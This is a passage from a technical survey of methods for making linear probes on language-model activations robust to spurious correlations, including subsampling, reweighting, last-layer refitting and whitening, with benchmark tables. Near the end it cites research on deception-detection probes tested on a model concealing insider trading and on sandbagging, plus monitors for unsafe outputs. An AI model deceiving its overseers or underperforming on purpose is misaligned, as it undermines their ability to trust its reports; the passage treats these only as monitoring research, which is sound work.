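The methods differ much more clearly in the last column. Without regularization, subsampling by group loses 1.5 points, while upsampling by group loses 12 and ends up only about 2 points above plain training. Group DRO loses 10.3 points and falls from first place to well behind subsampling. The theory of weighted training on separable data predicts this pattern, although the theory covers linear classifiers and the models here are whole networks.

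On Waterbirds, the best upsampled network trained for 3 of 360 passes through the data with a weight decay of 1, while the best subsampled network trained for about 175 passes with a weight decay of 0.01. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy over training, upsampling and group DRO peaked early and then declined, while group subsampling stayed fairly steady on all four datasets.

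Another small experiment, closer to a probe, used logistic regression on one real feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, as polarity does in the truth example, and was easier to learn than the real one. With plain training, the classifier used the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise features to memorize the minority. With subsampling, it learned to use the real feature. Upsampling had the same effect, but only when training stopped at a carefully chosen iteration.

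Stopping early also makes upsampling resemble subsampling, because the network sees every minority example many times before it has seen all the majority examples once. After $k$ draws with repetition from $N$ majority examples, the expected number of different examples seen is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^k\right)$$

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculate that an upsampled network has seen 44% of CelebA's majority examples after three passes, but that figure seems to be a mistake. If half the draws go to the 138,503 photographs of people who are not blond, the expected share is 44% after one pass and 83% after three. Upsampling therefore does resemble subsampling, but less than they suggest.

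Among the methods that use group labels, the only large gap is on MultiNLI, where group DRO leads the next best method by 8.4 points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that negation is only a mild spurious feature there, since few sentence pairs contain it, so removing the correlation entirely does more harm through lost data than good. Group DRO can correct the imbalance only as much as the group losses require. Later work supports the idea that the groups in this dataset should not be equalized. The learned example weights of Qiao and colleagues, which left the groups unequal, beat balanced refitting on MultiNLI, and Hill and colleagues found in 2025 that worst-group accuracy fell as they brought the groups close to equal size.

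Group labels also made tuning easier. Among the five best settings for upsampling by class on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%. For the methods that used group labels, the five best settings were within 2.7 points of each other on every dataset. Someone who could try fewer settings would lose much less accuracy with those methods.

### Training to convergence

Many people don't tune their training settings carefully. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested standard settings without early stopping. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, until the training loss was close to zero. They compared subsampling, upsampling and loss weighting, balancing classes rather than groups.

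On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and loss weighting both raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed and ended no better than without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class. On CelebA, upsampling by class draws each photograph of a blond person about 3.4 times per pass and every other photograph about 0.6 times. There are only 1,387 blond men, so a long run gives the network many chances to memorize them. Well-chosen early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, which agrees with the earlier results.

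Subsampling by class had the opposite pattern: it helped on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds. The group sizes explain why.

| Group | Training examples | After subsampling by class |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | about 56 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 |
| CelebA: not blond, female | 71,629 | about 12,550 |
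| CelebA: not blond, male | 66,874 | about 11,717 |
| CelebA: blond, female | 22,880 | 22,880 |
| CelebA: blond, male | 1,387 | 1,387 |

On Waterbirds, the larger class contains a small minority group, 184 images of landbirds on water. Randomly subsampling landbirds to balance the classes removes about 128 of these images, and the backgrounds within each class are still split 95 to 5, as in the truth example. On CelebA, the larger class is almost evenly split between women and men, so subsampling it doesn't shrink an already small group, and the share of blond men in the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

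Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advised against subsampling by class because it did worse than plain training on average. LaBonte and colleagues narrow that advice to datasets where the larger class has a small minority group. The results on CivilComments remain puzzling because its larger class has no small group, yet subsampling by class scored 10 points below plain training in the tuned comparison. In the later experiments, upsampling and loss weighting collapsed instead.

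In 2025, Hill and colleagues trained a group-balanced ResNet-50 and BERT to convergence under standard settings, which neither of these studies had done. Upsampling and loss weighting by group both collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and weighting also collapsed on MultiNLI. Subsampling by group did not collapse on any dataset, even Waterbirds, because it never removes examples from the smallest group. The 2021 finding that group subsampling withstands long training has therefore held up with different settings and stopping rules.

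LaBonte and colleagues also combined the two methods. They subsampled the larger class only part of the way, for example to three times the size of the smaller one, and upsampled the smaller class to make up the difference. This mixture beat subsampling, upsampling and loss weighting on Waterbirds (81.1% at a ratio of 2 to 1) and CivilComments (77.6% at 3 to 1), but subsampling alone was best on CelebA, at 74.1%. Keeping all the data and sampling at the intermediate ratio did worse than the mixture because the classes stayed imbalanced. A probe builder could apply the mixture to groups. With 150 statements in each majority group of the truth example and balanced weights, the effective size is 300, compared with 200 for subsampling and 360 for full reweighting. Nobody in these studies tested this on probes.

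Choosing the mixture's ratio normally requires group labels on held-out data. LaBonte and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary labels, gave the same method and ratio as selecting by worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. The earlier finding that selection without group labels hurts performance concerned selection by average accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with this result. Worst-class accuracy works when the group with the lowest accuracy belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy, as blond men do. It would fail in the truth example, because a probe that reads only polarity scores 90% on both true and false statements.

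### Larger networks

Sagawa and colleagues found that wider networks did worse on minority groups when trained with reweighting. LaBonte and colleagues tested the same question on pretrained networks, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 from 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters and five sizes of BERT. With a suitable method of class balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points for networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points for those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger networks had the same or lower worst-group accuracy, with the largest drops on CivilComments.

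The two results differ in several ways besides the balancing. LaBonte and colleagues started from pretrained networks, while the widest networks in the older study were not pretrained. Architecture matters too, since class balancing raised the scores of ResNets on CelebA without changing how they scaled with size. On Waterbirds, it improved the scaling of ResNets whether LaBonte and colleagues trained the whole network or only a linear layer on top. The linear-layer result is the most relevant to probes, and it suggests that a larger model's size alone doesn't put a probe at a disadvantage, provided the training data are balanced in a way that suits them.

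Some of the accuracy gap between groups remains after balancing. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread in the last hidden layer of their class-balanced networks, using the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix (the variance along its most variable direction). In nearly every run, the minority group in a class had a larger eigenvalue than the majority group. If two groups' centres are equally far from a boundary, the group that spreads more widely has more members on the wrong side. The class with the largest imbalance in eigenvalues usually also had the largest gap in accuracy, but this is a correlation, and they offer no method to correct the imbalance.

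### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids long weighted training of the whole network. It goes as follows.

1. Train the whole network by plain training.
2. Take half of the validation set, which has group labels, and subsample it until every group is as large as the smallest.
3. Compute the last hidden layer's features for these examples and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
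4. Repeat the second and third steps for ten random subsamples and average the ten sets of weights.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty on the other half of the validation set.

Apart from the first step, this is a recipe for fitting a group-balanced probe. The 2023 paper *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, compares it with simpler ways to refit the last layer. Every refit used gradient descent with a fixed $\ell_2$ penalty on the same half of the validation set, and only the balancing method changed. The table lists worst-group accuracies in percent.

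| How the network was trained or refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no refit | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| Refit, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Refit, subsampled by class | 92.1 | 74.6 | 80.2 | 64.5 |
| Refit, upsampled by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Refit, subsampled by group | 91.6 | 88.1 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
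| Refit, upsampled by group | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting, original version | 91.1 | 89.4 | 78.8 | 72.6 |

The plain networks here score far below those in the tuned comparison on CelebA (44.1% against 79.7%) because they were trained without tuning or early stopping. Refitting makes up most of that difference in minutes. The group-balanced refits match or beat the best tuned whole networks on three of the four datasets, but on MultiNLI tuned group DRO is still ahead by more than 5 points. The comparison somewhat favors refitting, which used half of the validation set for training while the whole networks did not.

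The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each kind of bird. Even the refit with no balancing therefore used data in which the background carried no information about the bird, which is why it gained more than 15 points. All four balanced refits score within a point of each other, so the results on this dataset don't show which is best.

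Class balancing alone raised worst-group accuracy over an unbalanced refit by about 32 points on CelebA and 23 points on CivilComments. Group labels added almost nothing further on CivilComments. On CelebA, group balancing added another 13 points because blond men are rare within the blond class.

The choice between subsampling and upsampling mattered little in a refit. The largest difference was 2.6 points, in favour of upsampling by group on CivilComments, and most differences were within the variation between runs. Compared with plain training, a refit on group-balanced data lowered average accuracy by about 2 points on CelebA and 4.5 on CivilComments, left it unchanged on MultiNLI and raised it modestly on Waterbirds.

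### How few minority examples a refit needs

*Towards Last-layer Retraining* also tests how worst-group accuracy grows with the number of minority examples. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar started from a group-balanced refitting set, removed part of the worst group, and replaced it with other examples with the same label, so the total and the class balance stayed the same. For CelebA the full set had only 92 photographs per group, or 368 in all, a size familiar to people who train probes.

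| Share of the worst group's examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 37.5% | 80.2 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |

At a share of 25%, the CelebA set contained 23 blond men and 161 blond women, a 7-to-1 imbalance within the class, and still reached 78.2%. Averaged over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst group's examples brought 67% of the total improvement over plain training, so a few minority examples help much more than none. On CivilComments the curve is nearly flat, which again suggests that most of the improvement there came from balancing the classes. The curve is also nearly flat on MultiNLI, but the classes there were almost equal from the start, and the scores stay close to the 67.4% of plain training.

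However, the ResNet-50 had already learned to recognize blond hair before the refit, so a probe on a language model would probably gain less from 23 minority statements.

### Why refitting works

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar also reported a "free lunch". They held out 5% of the training data, trained the network on the other 95% with class-balanced batches, and refitted the last layer on the held-out part, again with balanced classes. Although the held-out part was as skewed between groups as the rest, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments and from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA. Refitting on training data the network had already seen did not help, a difference they could not explain.

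Hill and colleagues first considered whether neural collapse might explain the benefit of fitting a classifier to held-out data. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples with the same label shrink to a single point. If training examples had collapsed and held-out ones had not, a classifier fitted to the held-out features might come close to the max-margin boundary and rely less on the spurious feature. But collapse did not occur within the usual length of training, or even three times that length, and a refitted layer was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

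That slowness is in line with the theory. The worst-case bound on the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\log\log t}{\log t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces this expression only from 0.28 to 0.19. Example weights therefore keep some influence on a refitted layer when training ends early. A probe fitted with a solver that uses second derivatives gets closer to the limit in far fewer steps, so this protection doesn't carry over to it.

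Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, the balance of the refitting data, by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1. They compared each refitted network with one trained normally on all the data, including the held-out part. A refitted network scored about as well as a fully trained network whose data had the same group ratio as the refitting set. The two scores were strongly correlated on Waterbirds and CivilComments (above 0.9 on average) but less reliably so on CelebA, where the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 depending on the ratio.

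On the original benchmarks, with their natural group ratios, an unbalanced refit was never clearly better than plain training and was sometimes worse. Hill and colleagues attribute the free lunch to the baseline networks used in 2023, which had been trained with upsampling by class. That upsampling damages whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, and refitting undid the damage. They attribute the gains on Waterbirds to the balanced validation set, but the 2023 experiment also showed a gain of about 5 points when the held-out data came from the training set. Runs of the original network varied by 3.2 points, so chance may account for some of that gain.

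Refitting with balanced classes reached the accuracy of the best class-balanced network even when the original training had used a harmful method. Hill and colleagues argue that a refit avoids the collapse seen in whole networks because the features stay fixed. This is encouraging for probes, which never change the model's features. Hill and colleagues also expect refitting methods without group labels to do no better than group-balanced refitting.

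Hill and colleagues' results are less favourable to weighting than the 2023 table. On CelebA, refitting on data subsampled by group consistently beat refitting with upsampled or weighted groups, whichever balancing method was used to train the original network. Their refits had no explicit penalty, while the 2023 experiments used a small one. This may explain the difference, given how weights behave on separable data, but the two sets of experiments also differ in other settings.

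### Guessing which examples are in the minority

Several methods need no group labels for training because they infer which examples to upweight. One of them, Just Train Twice, did not do well in the tuned comparison. It beat plain training by 0.6 points on average, but on CelebA it scored 4 points lower, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. Upsampling by class is simpler, has fewer settings to tune, and did about 2 points better on average.

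The method assumes that a briefly trained network makes most of its errors on minority examples. *Towards Last-layer Retraining* reports that this failed on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early network's errors were a poor guide to the minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues later attributed such declines to class upsampling. By their account, whether the errors identify minority examples depends on how the classes were balanced when training the first network.

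Automatic feature reweighting, a method from 2023, applies a similar idea to the last layer. It gives held-out example $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is 1 divided by the number of examples with that label, and $\gamma$ is a tuned constant. Examples that the network gets wrong have a low $\hat p_i$ and so receive a large weight. At $\gamma = 0$ the method reduces to class weighting.

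For the truth example, suppose a first probe uses only polarity and is 90% confident each time. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on majority statements and 0.1 on minority ones, so minority statements get $e^{0.8\gamma}$ times as much weight. With $\gamma = 2.75$, that factor is about 9, the same as full group balancing, but the method uses no polarity labels. Hill and colleagues describe it as another way to balance groups.

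If the first probe has fitted every training statement, all the probabilities are close to 1 and the weights are nearly equal, which is one reason to compute them on held-out data. A mislabelled majority statement can't be told apart from a minority statement, so it also gets nine times the normal weight. In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar fine-tuned the last layer on the examples that the network had misclassified most badly. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, the layer fitted less than 1% of these examples, so they were too hard, or too often mislabelled, for the frozen features. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 62.7%.

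Selecting examples on which the final network disagreed with an earlier copy of itself worked better there, at 79.1%, and came within about 3 points of group-balanced refitting on all four datasets. This method needed class labels for fewer than 3% of the held-out examples, but it still needed group labels to choose its settings. Choosing the examples at random did surprisingly well on Waterbirds (91.1%) and CivilComments (80.5%), so much of the benefit on those two datasets comes from class balancing and fresh data rather than from how the examples are chosen.

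### A check with scarce data

All the benchmark results above depend on a validation set with enough minority examples to choose settings. Delzer and Bender (2026) removed that advantage in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They built synthetic and real image datasets with very few examples and an extremely strong spurious correlation, which they kept in the validation data. They then compared five ways to correct an image network that had already learned the spurious feature, including deep feature reweighting and group DRO (applied after the initial training).

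Both balancing methods generally did worse than methods based on explanations of what the network uses. The most consistent of these was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters training images to change the network's decision and adds the altered images to the training set. Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced this method, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the result fits the arithmetic of effective sample size, because balancing can only redistribute the weight of existing minority examples, while the altered images add new ones. Negated statements likewise add new examples when training a truth probe.

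Delzer and Bender also found that minority examples were so scarce in the validation sets that tuning and model selection became unreliable. All the tuned scores in the first table depend on that step. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men. A method that looks best after 50 random trials with that many minority examples may not be best when there are only five.

Group labels were a further obstacle. Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs them twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, an automated tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance, the conditions in which balancing is most needed.

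### Rankings by dataset and by trained part

The two large tables can be used to compare training a whole network with refitting its last layer. Because the data and the tuning differ, only the order of the methods within each table is comparable, not the scores. Each cell in the table below gives a method's rank among five (1 is best), first for the tuned whole networks of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues and then for the refits in *Towards Last-layer Retraining*. Bold cells mark a change of two or more places. An asterisk marks whole-network results that collapsed when LaBonte and colleagues or Hill and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings.

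Subsampling ranks differently in whole networks and in refits. In a tuned whole network, subsampling by group ranks first or second on every dataset, but in a refit it drops to fourth on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where the balanced refits score within about 3 points of each other. Subsampling by class ranks last on three datasets for whole networks and moves up to the middle in refits on two of them. Upsampling by group ranks first or second on every dataset in both settings, as long as the whole network is regularized or its training is stopped in time.

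| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 4 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Subsampling by class | **5 / 3** | 4 / 3 | **5 / 3** | 5 / 5 |
| Upsampling by class | **3 / 1** | 3* / 4 | 3* / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Subsampling by group | **1 / 4** | 1 / 1 | **2 / 4** | 2 / 2 |
| Upsampling by group | 2 / 2 | 2* / 2 | 1* / 1 | 1 / 1 |

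## Small probe training sets

Probes are usually trained on far less data than the benchmark networks. A typical training set has between a few dozen and a few thousand examples, each with thousands of activation dimensions, so the data are almost always separable. A difference-in-means probe can still be balanced exactly with no settings to tune, but a logistic probe can lose its balance when the regularization penalty is weak.

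### Difference-in-means probes

The weight vector $w$ of a difference-in-means probe is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. Computing it requires no optimization, so separable data cause no problems.

Without balancing, the probe still picks up polarity. Suppose a statement's activation is a constant plus $\tau t_G + p\,u$ and noise, where $\tau$ and $p$ are $+1$ or $-1$ for truth and polarity as before, $t_G$ is the truth direction, and $u$ is the shift that polarity causes in true and false statements alike. In the truth example, the average of $p$ is $0.8$ among true statements and $-0.8$ among false ones. The difference of the class means is therefore

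$$2t_G + 1.6\,u$$

To balance the probe, compute the mean of each of the four groups and give them equal weight:

$$w = \tfrac12\left(m_{\text{true, aff.}} + m_{\text{true, neg.}}\right) - \tfrac12\left(m_{\text{false, aff.}} + m_{\text{false, neg.}}\right)$$

After balancing, $p$ averages zero in both classes, so $u$ cancels from the difference between the class means, leaving $2t_G$. A term $\tau p\,t_P$, where $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, would cancel too. The boundary lies halfway between the two balanced class means.

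Subsampling to 50 statements per group also removes $u$, but it leaves more noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension, a class mean computed from 100 subsampled statements has variance $0.01\sigma^2$. Averaging the group means gives

$$\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{450} + \frac{\sigma^2}{50}\right) = 0.0056\,\sigma^2$$

which is 1.8 times lower, the same ratio as between the effective sizes of 360 and 200.

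In high dimensions this difference affects accuracy. Suppose the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, true and false statements lie $6\sigma$ apart, and affirmative and negated statements lie $6\sigma$ apart in a perpendicular direction. A probe using the exact truth direction would be 99.9% accurate. The balanced estimate is a vector of length $6\sigma$ in the right direction plus a noise vector of length about $6.7\sigma$, so true and false statements are only about two thirds as far apart along the estimated direction as along the truth direction.

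| Difference-in-means probe | Variance of a class mean | Polarity shift in $w$ | Accuracy on minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | $0.002\sigma^2$ | $1.6\,u$ | 66% |
| Subsample of 200 | $0.01\sigma^2$ | none | 95% |
| Averaged group means | $0.0056\sigma^2$ | none | 98% |

Real activations don't have equal noise in every dimension, so the accuracies are only illustrative.

Despite the cancellation, the scores still depend on polarity if $t_G$ and $u$ aren't at right angles. With a cosine of 0.3 between them and the same lengths as before, true affirmative statements would lie $3.9\sigma$ from the boundary and true negated ones only $2.1\sigma$, even with unlimited data. One remedy is to estimate $u$ from the same group means, as the balanced difference between affirmative and negated statements, and remove that direction from $w$.

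A related method centres the labels within each value of the spurious feature. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) estimates a direction for unsafe tool calls in language models from requests in five languages. Each request's score is the fraction of the model's responses to it that were unsafe. The method subtracts the language's average score from each request's score, multiplies the request's activation by the result, averages the products within each language, and sums these averages across languages. A language's average activation therefore doesn't contribute to the direction, even if the model misbehaves more often in that language.

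Applying the same formula to the truth example, with labels $+1$ and $-1$ centred within each polarity, gives exactly 0.36 times the balanced $w$. The two methods differ when one polarity is more skewed than the other. If a share $q$ of a polarity's statements is true, centring weights that polarity's difference between true and false statements in proportion to $q(1-q)$, so the noisier difference counts for less. Bonás and colleagues use their directions to change a model's behaviour, so their results don't measure how well centring balances a probe.

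### Logistic probes

Unlike difference-in-means probes, logistic probes can also learn which dimensions are noisy. But they are fitted by optimization, so on separable data the example weights work only with a strong enough penalty. The table compares the options for the truth example.

| Probe | Effective size | Settings to tune | Balanced at a weak penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averaged group means | 360 | None | Yes (no penalty) |
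| Logistic, one subsample | 200 | Penalty | Yes |
| Logistic, balanced weights | 360 | Penalty | No |
| Logistic, ten random subsamples averaged | 333 | Penalty | Yes |

Weighting has the largest effective size of the logistic options, but it relies on choosing the penalty well. With 10 held-out statements in each minority group, that choice is unreliable. Subsampling is safer because a badly chosen penalty can then make the probe inaccurate but can't bring back the correlation between polarity and truth.

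When averaging over subsamples, ten random draws of 50 from a majority group of 450 include only about 69% of its statements. A better method is to shuffle each majority group, divide it into nine blocks of 50, and train each probe on one block from each majority group plus all 100 minority statements. The nine fits together use every majority statement exactly once, and their average loss has the full effective size of 360. Averaging the nine difference-in-means probes gives exactly the balanced $w$ above, but the equivalence is only approximate for logistic probes, because fitting them is not linear in the data.

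### Evidence from language-model activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant study of probes in small and imbalanced datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. The study tests whether probes on these features beat probes on the raw activations when data are poor.

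They collected 113 binary classification datasets and recorded the last token's activations in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. In the scarcity experiments, the training sets ranged from 2 to 1,024 examples in 20 steps. In the imbalance experiments, the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95% in 19 steps. The baselines were logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

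For each dataset and condition, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with sparse autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Including the sparse autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any sample size or class ratio. With large, balanced training sets, a sparse autoencoder probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Probes on the raw activations are therefore a reasonable default even with few examples.

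The imbalance in these experiments was between classes, and the test set had the same class ratio as the training set. No spurious feature varied independently of the label, so the results don't show how probes behave when a group is rare. AUC doesn't change if imbalance only shifts the constant $b$, although accuracy on the rare class may fall sharply.

Imbalance can also affect feature selection before fitting. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes. In the truth example, this method would select a polarity feature as easily as a truth feature. Ranking the features by the difference between balanced class means would avoid this.

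Bakker and Louizos (2026) test weighting directly in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Their probes detect unsafe responses by six language models to prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, with 1,000 prompts from each dataset. They used 600 prompts for training and labelled the responses with a separate safety model. Each probe's 600 features are the angles between the current activation and the activations on 600 reference prompts, which allows a probe trained on one model to run on another.

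Unsafe responses were rare for most models, so class weighting might have helped. The table shows how much adding class weights to a linear probe changed its AUC, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Probe tested on the same model | Probe transferred to another model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Toxic-chat | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Three of the four changes were negative, and Bakker and Louizos conclude that class weighting isn't generally beneficial for these linear probes. Similarly, recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose slightly for BeaverTails probes on the same model and fell elsewhere. Neither measure depends on the constant $b$, which class weights often affect most. The comparison was also between default and weighted training, and tuning the penalty for the weights might have given a different result.

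Class weighting did substantially help the attention probes that Bakker and Louizos also trained, which learn how much weight to give each token of the response before classifying it. These probes did much worse than linear probes without class weights, which closed part of the gap. Bakker and Louizos suggest that when unsafe examples are rare, training does little to make an attention probe find the informative tokens. So the result for linear probes may not hold for probes with more to learn.

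Bakker and Louizos, like Kantamneni and colleagues, tested class balance rather than group balance, so the disappointing result for class weighting is not evidence against group weighting. Bürger and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They added negated statements to their training set, but these filled two empty groups, so the experiment did not compare ways of balancing groups of unequal size.

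### Whitening

Whitening changes the activations instead of the examples. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them), and divides each component by its standard deviation. The resulting components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

Holstege and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on whitening, explain how this changes the $\ell_2$ penalty. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along component $k$, $z_k$ the whitened coordinate and $v_k$ the probe's weight on it. The original coordinate is $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,z_k$, so the original weight must be $v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ to give the same score. The squared length of the weight vector is then

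$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If polarity has variance 10 and truth has variance 1, relying on polarity incurs a tenth of the penalty for the same effect on the scores. The max-margin classifier also favors polarity, because it is the separating classifier with the smallest $\lVert w \rVert^2$. After whitening, the penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$, which no longer favors polarity.

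On centred data, the squared length of the whitened weight vector equals the sum of the squared training margins, divided by $n-1$. Minimizing this length while keeping every margin at 1 or more therefore discourages margins larger than necessary. Whitening penalizes a probe that reads polarity and memorizes the exceptions, because such a probe gives the majority statements unnecessarily large margins.

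Whitening does not remove the correlation between polarity and truth. Holstege and colleagues prove what happens in a synthetic model in which a real and a spurious feature agree in 90% of examples and there are more noise dimensions than examples. Let both features be centred at $+1$ or $-1$ with noise of variance $s^2$. As the data grow, the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the real one approaches

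$$\frac{\rho s^2}{1 + s^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad \rho = 0.8$$

once the spurious feature has been put on the same scale as the real one. The ratio no longer depends on how strongly the spurious feature shifts the activations. It is 0.02 when $s = 0.1$, 0.19 when $s = 1/3$ (the noise level in the difference-in-means example) and 0.59 when $s = 1$. If the real feature is noisy, then, a whitened probe still relies heavily on the spurious one. The formula gives 0 when $\rho = 0$, which is what balancing the groups achieves, so the two methods address different parts of the problem.

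#### Benchmark results

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on the last layers of fine-tuned networks. They balanced the classes but not the groups, and chose the penalty without group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features. It also helped on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not significant. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may legitimately need them.

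Standardization, which rescales each coordinate to variance 1 without removing correlations, was 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds and about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. On CelebA with a more recent image network, standardization and whitening did about equally well. Many people standardize activations before fitting a probe, so the effect of standardization is worth checking.

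They then added whitening to deep feature reweighting, which already balances the groups. Worst-group accuracy improved on Waterbirds but did not change significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. The pattern was the same with automatic feature reweighting. With both methods, the balanced probes on CelebA and MultiNLI already relied much less on high-variance directions, so whitening had little to correct.

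The Waterbirds experiment comes closest to probing with a small dataset. Its validation set was as skewed as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land. During tuning, Holstege and colleagues fitted the probes on half of the validation set, so each group-balanced sample had only 24 to 28 images for 2,048 features. They whitened each sample separately and converted the weights back to the original coordinates before averaging the probes. They then repeated this on the full validation set, with 52 images per sample.

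The features came from a network trained on the bird labels, so they are easier to learn from in such small samples than language-model activations would be.

#### When examples and dimensions are about equal in number

Whitening requires estimating the variance in every direction, and the estimate is poor when there are about as many examples as dimensions. Some directions then appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by their tiny estimated standard deviations inflates them. The probe can use these inflated noise directions to fit the labels.

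In the synthetic model with 1,000 examples, whitening with the raw estimate did badly with about 1,000 noise dimensions, but much better with fewer or more. This matches the theory. When there are more dimensions $d$ than examples $n$, the squared length of the noise weights, divided by $n$, is proportional to $d/(d-n)$. For a probe with $d = 4{,}096$, this factor is 1.05 at 200 statements, 1.3 at 1,000 and 21 at 3,900. Growing the training set toward 4,096 statements could therefore make a whitened probe worse. Real activations vary very unequally across dimensions, so the worst training set size may be different.

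Shrinking the estimated variances keeps the smallest ones from being too close to zero. Holstege and colleagues use an estimator by Ledoit and Wolf that adjusts each variance separately. The shrunk estimate did slightly better on average than the raw one on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the difference was not significant.

Shrinkage matters for another reason when a probe has fewer training statements than dimensions. Whitening without shrinkage then places all the training statements at equal distances from one another. If half the statements are true and half are false, the max-margin probe gives every statement a margin of exactly 1, whatever its example weight. Without a penalty, example weights therefore cannot restore balance on the whitened activations, just as they cannot on raw activations.

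### A few principal components

A probe can keep only a few directions instead of rescaling all of them. A linear probe on 20 principal components has 21 parameters, far too few to memorize 100 minority statements. Balanced weights then keep much of their effect even with a weak penalty, unless truth and polarity together separate the data in those components.

The components kept may be the wrong ones, because principal components are ranked by variance, without regard to the labels, and skewed training data distort them. In the earlier example, truth and polarity each shift an activation by $3\sigma$ in either direction. In the full training set the variance is $17.2\sigma^2$ along the direction in which truth and polarity rise together and only $2.8\sigma^2$ along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. A probe that kept just the larger component could not tell true negated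 statements from false affirmative ones, because it would place both at the same point. Balancing the groups before computing the components gives truth and polarity the same variance, $10\sigma^2$.

Evidence from deception probes also suggests that variance is a poor guide. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on three other deception datasets. In two of these, a model that has engaged in insider trading either reports on it or is asked to confirm it. The third involves sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

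Yoo and Skapars first kept the 100 components with the most variance in the role-playing data. Probes trained on each test dataset within these 100 components had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components contained the information needed. Probes trained on role-playing did much worse on two of the datasets. They then searched for better subsets by adding one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUC on the test domain. The probes' weights still came from the role-playing data. The table shows the results.

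| Components used | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
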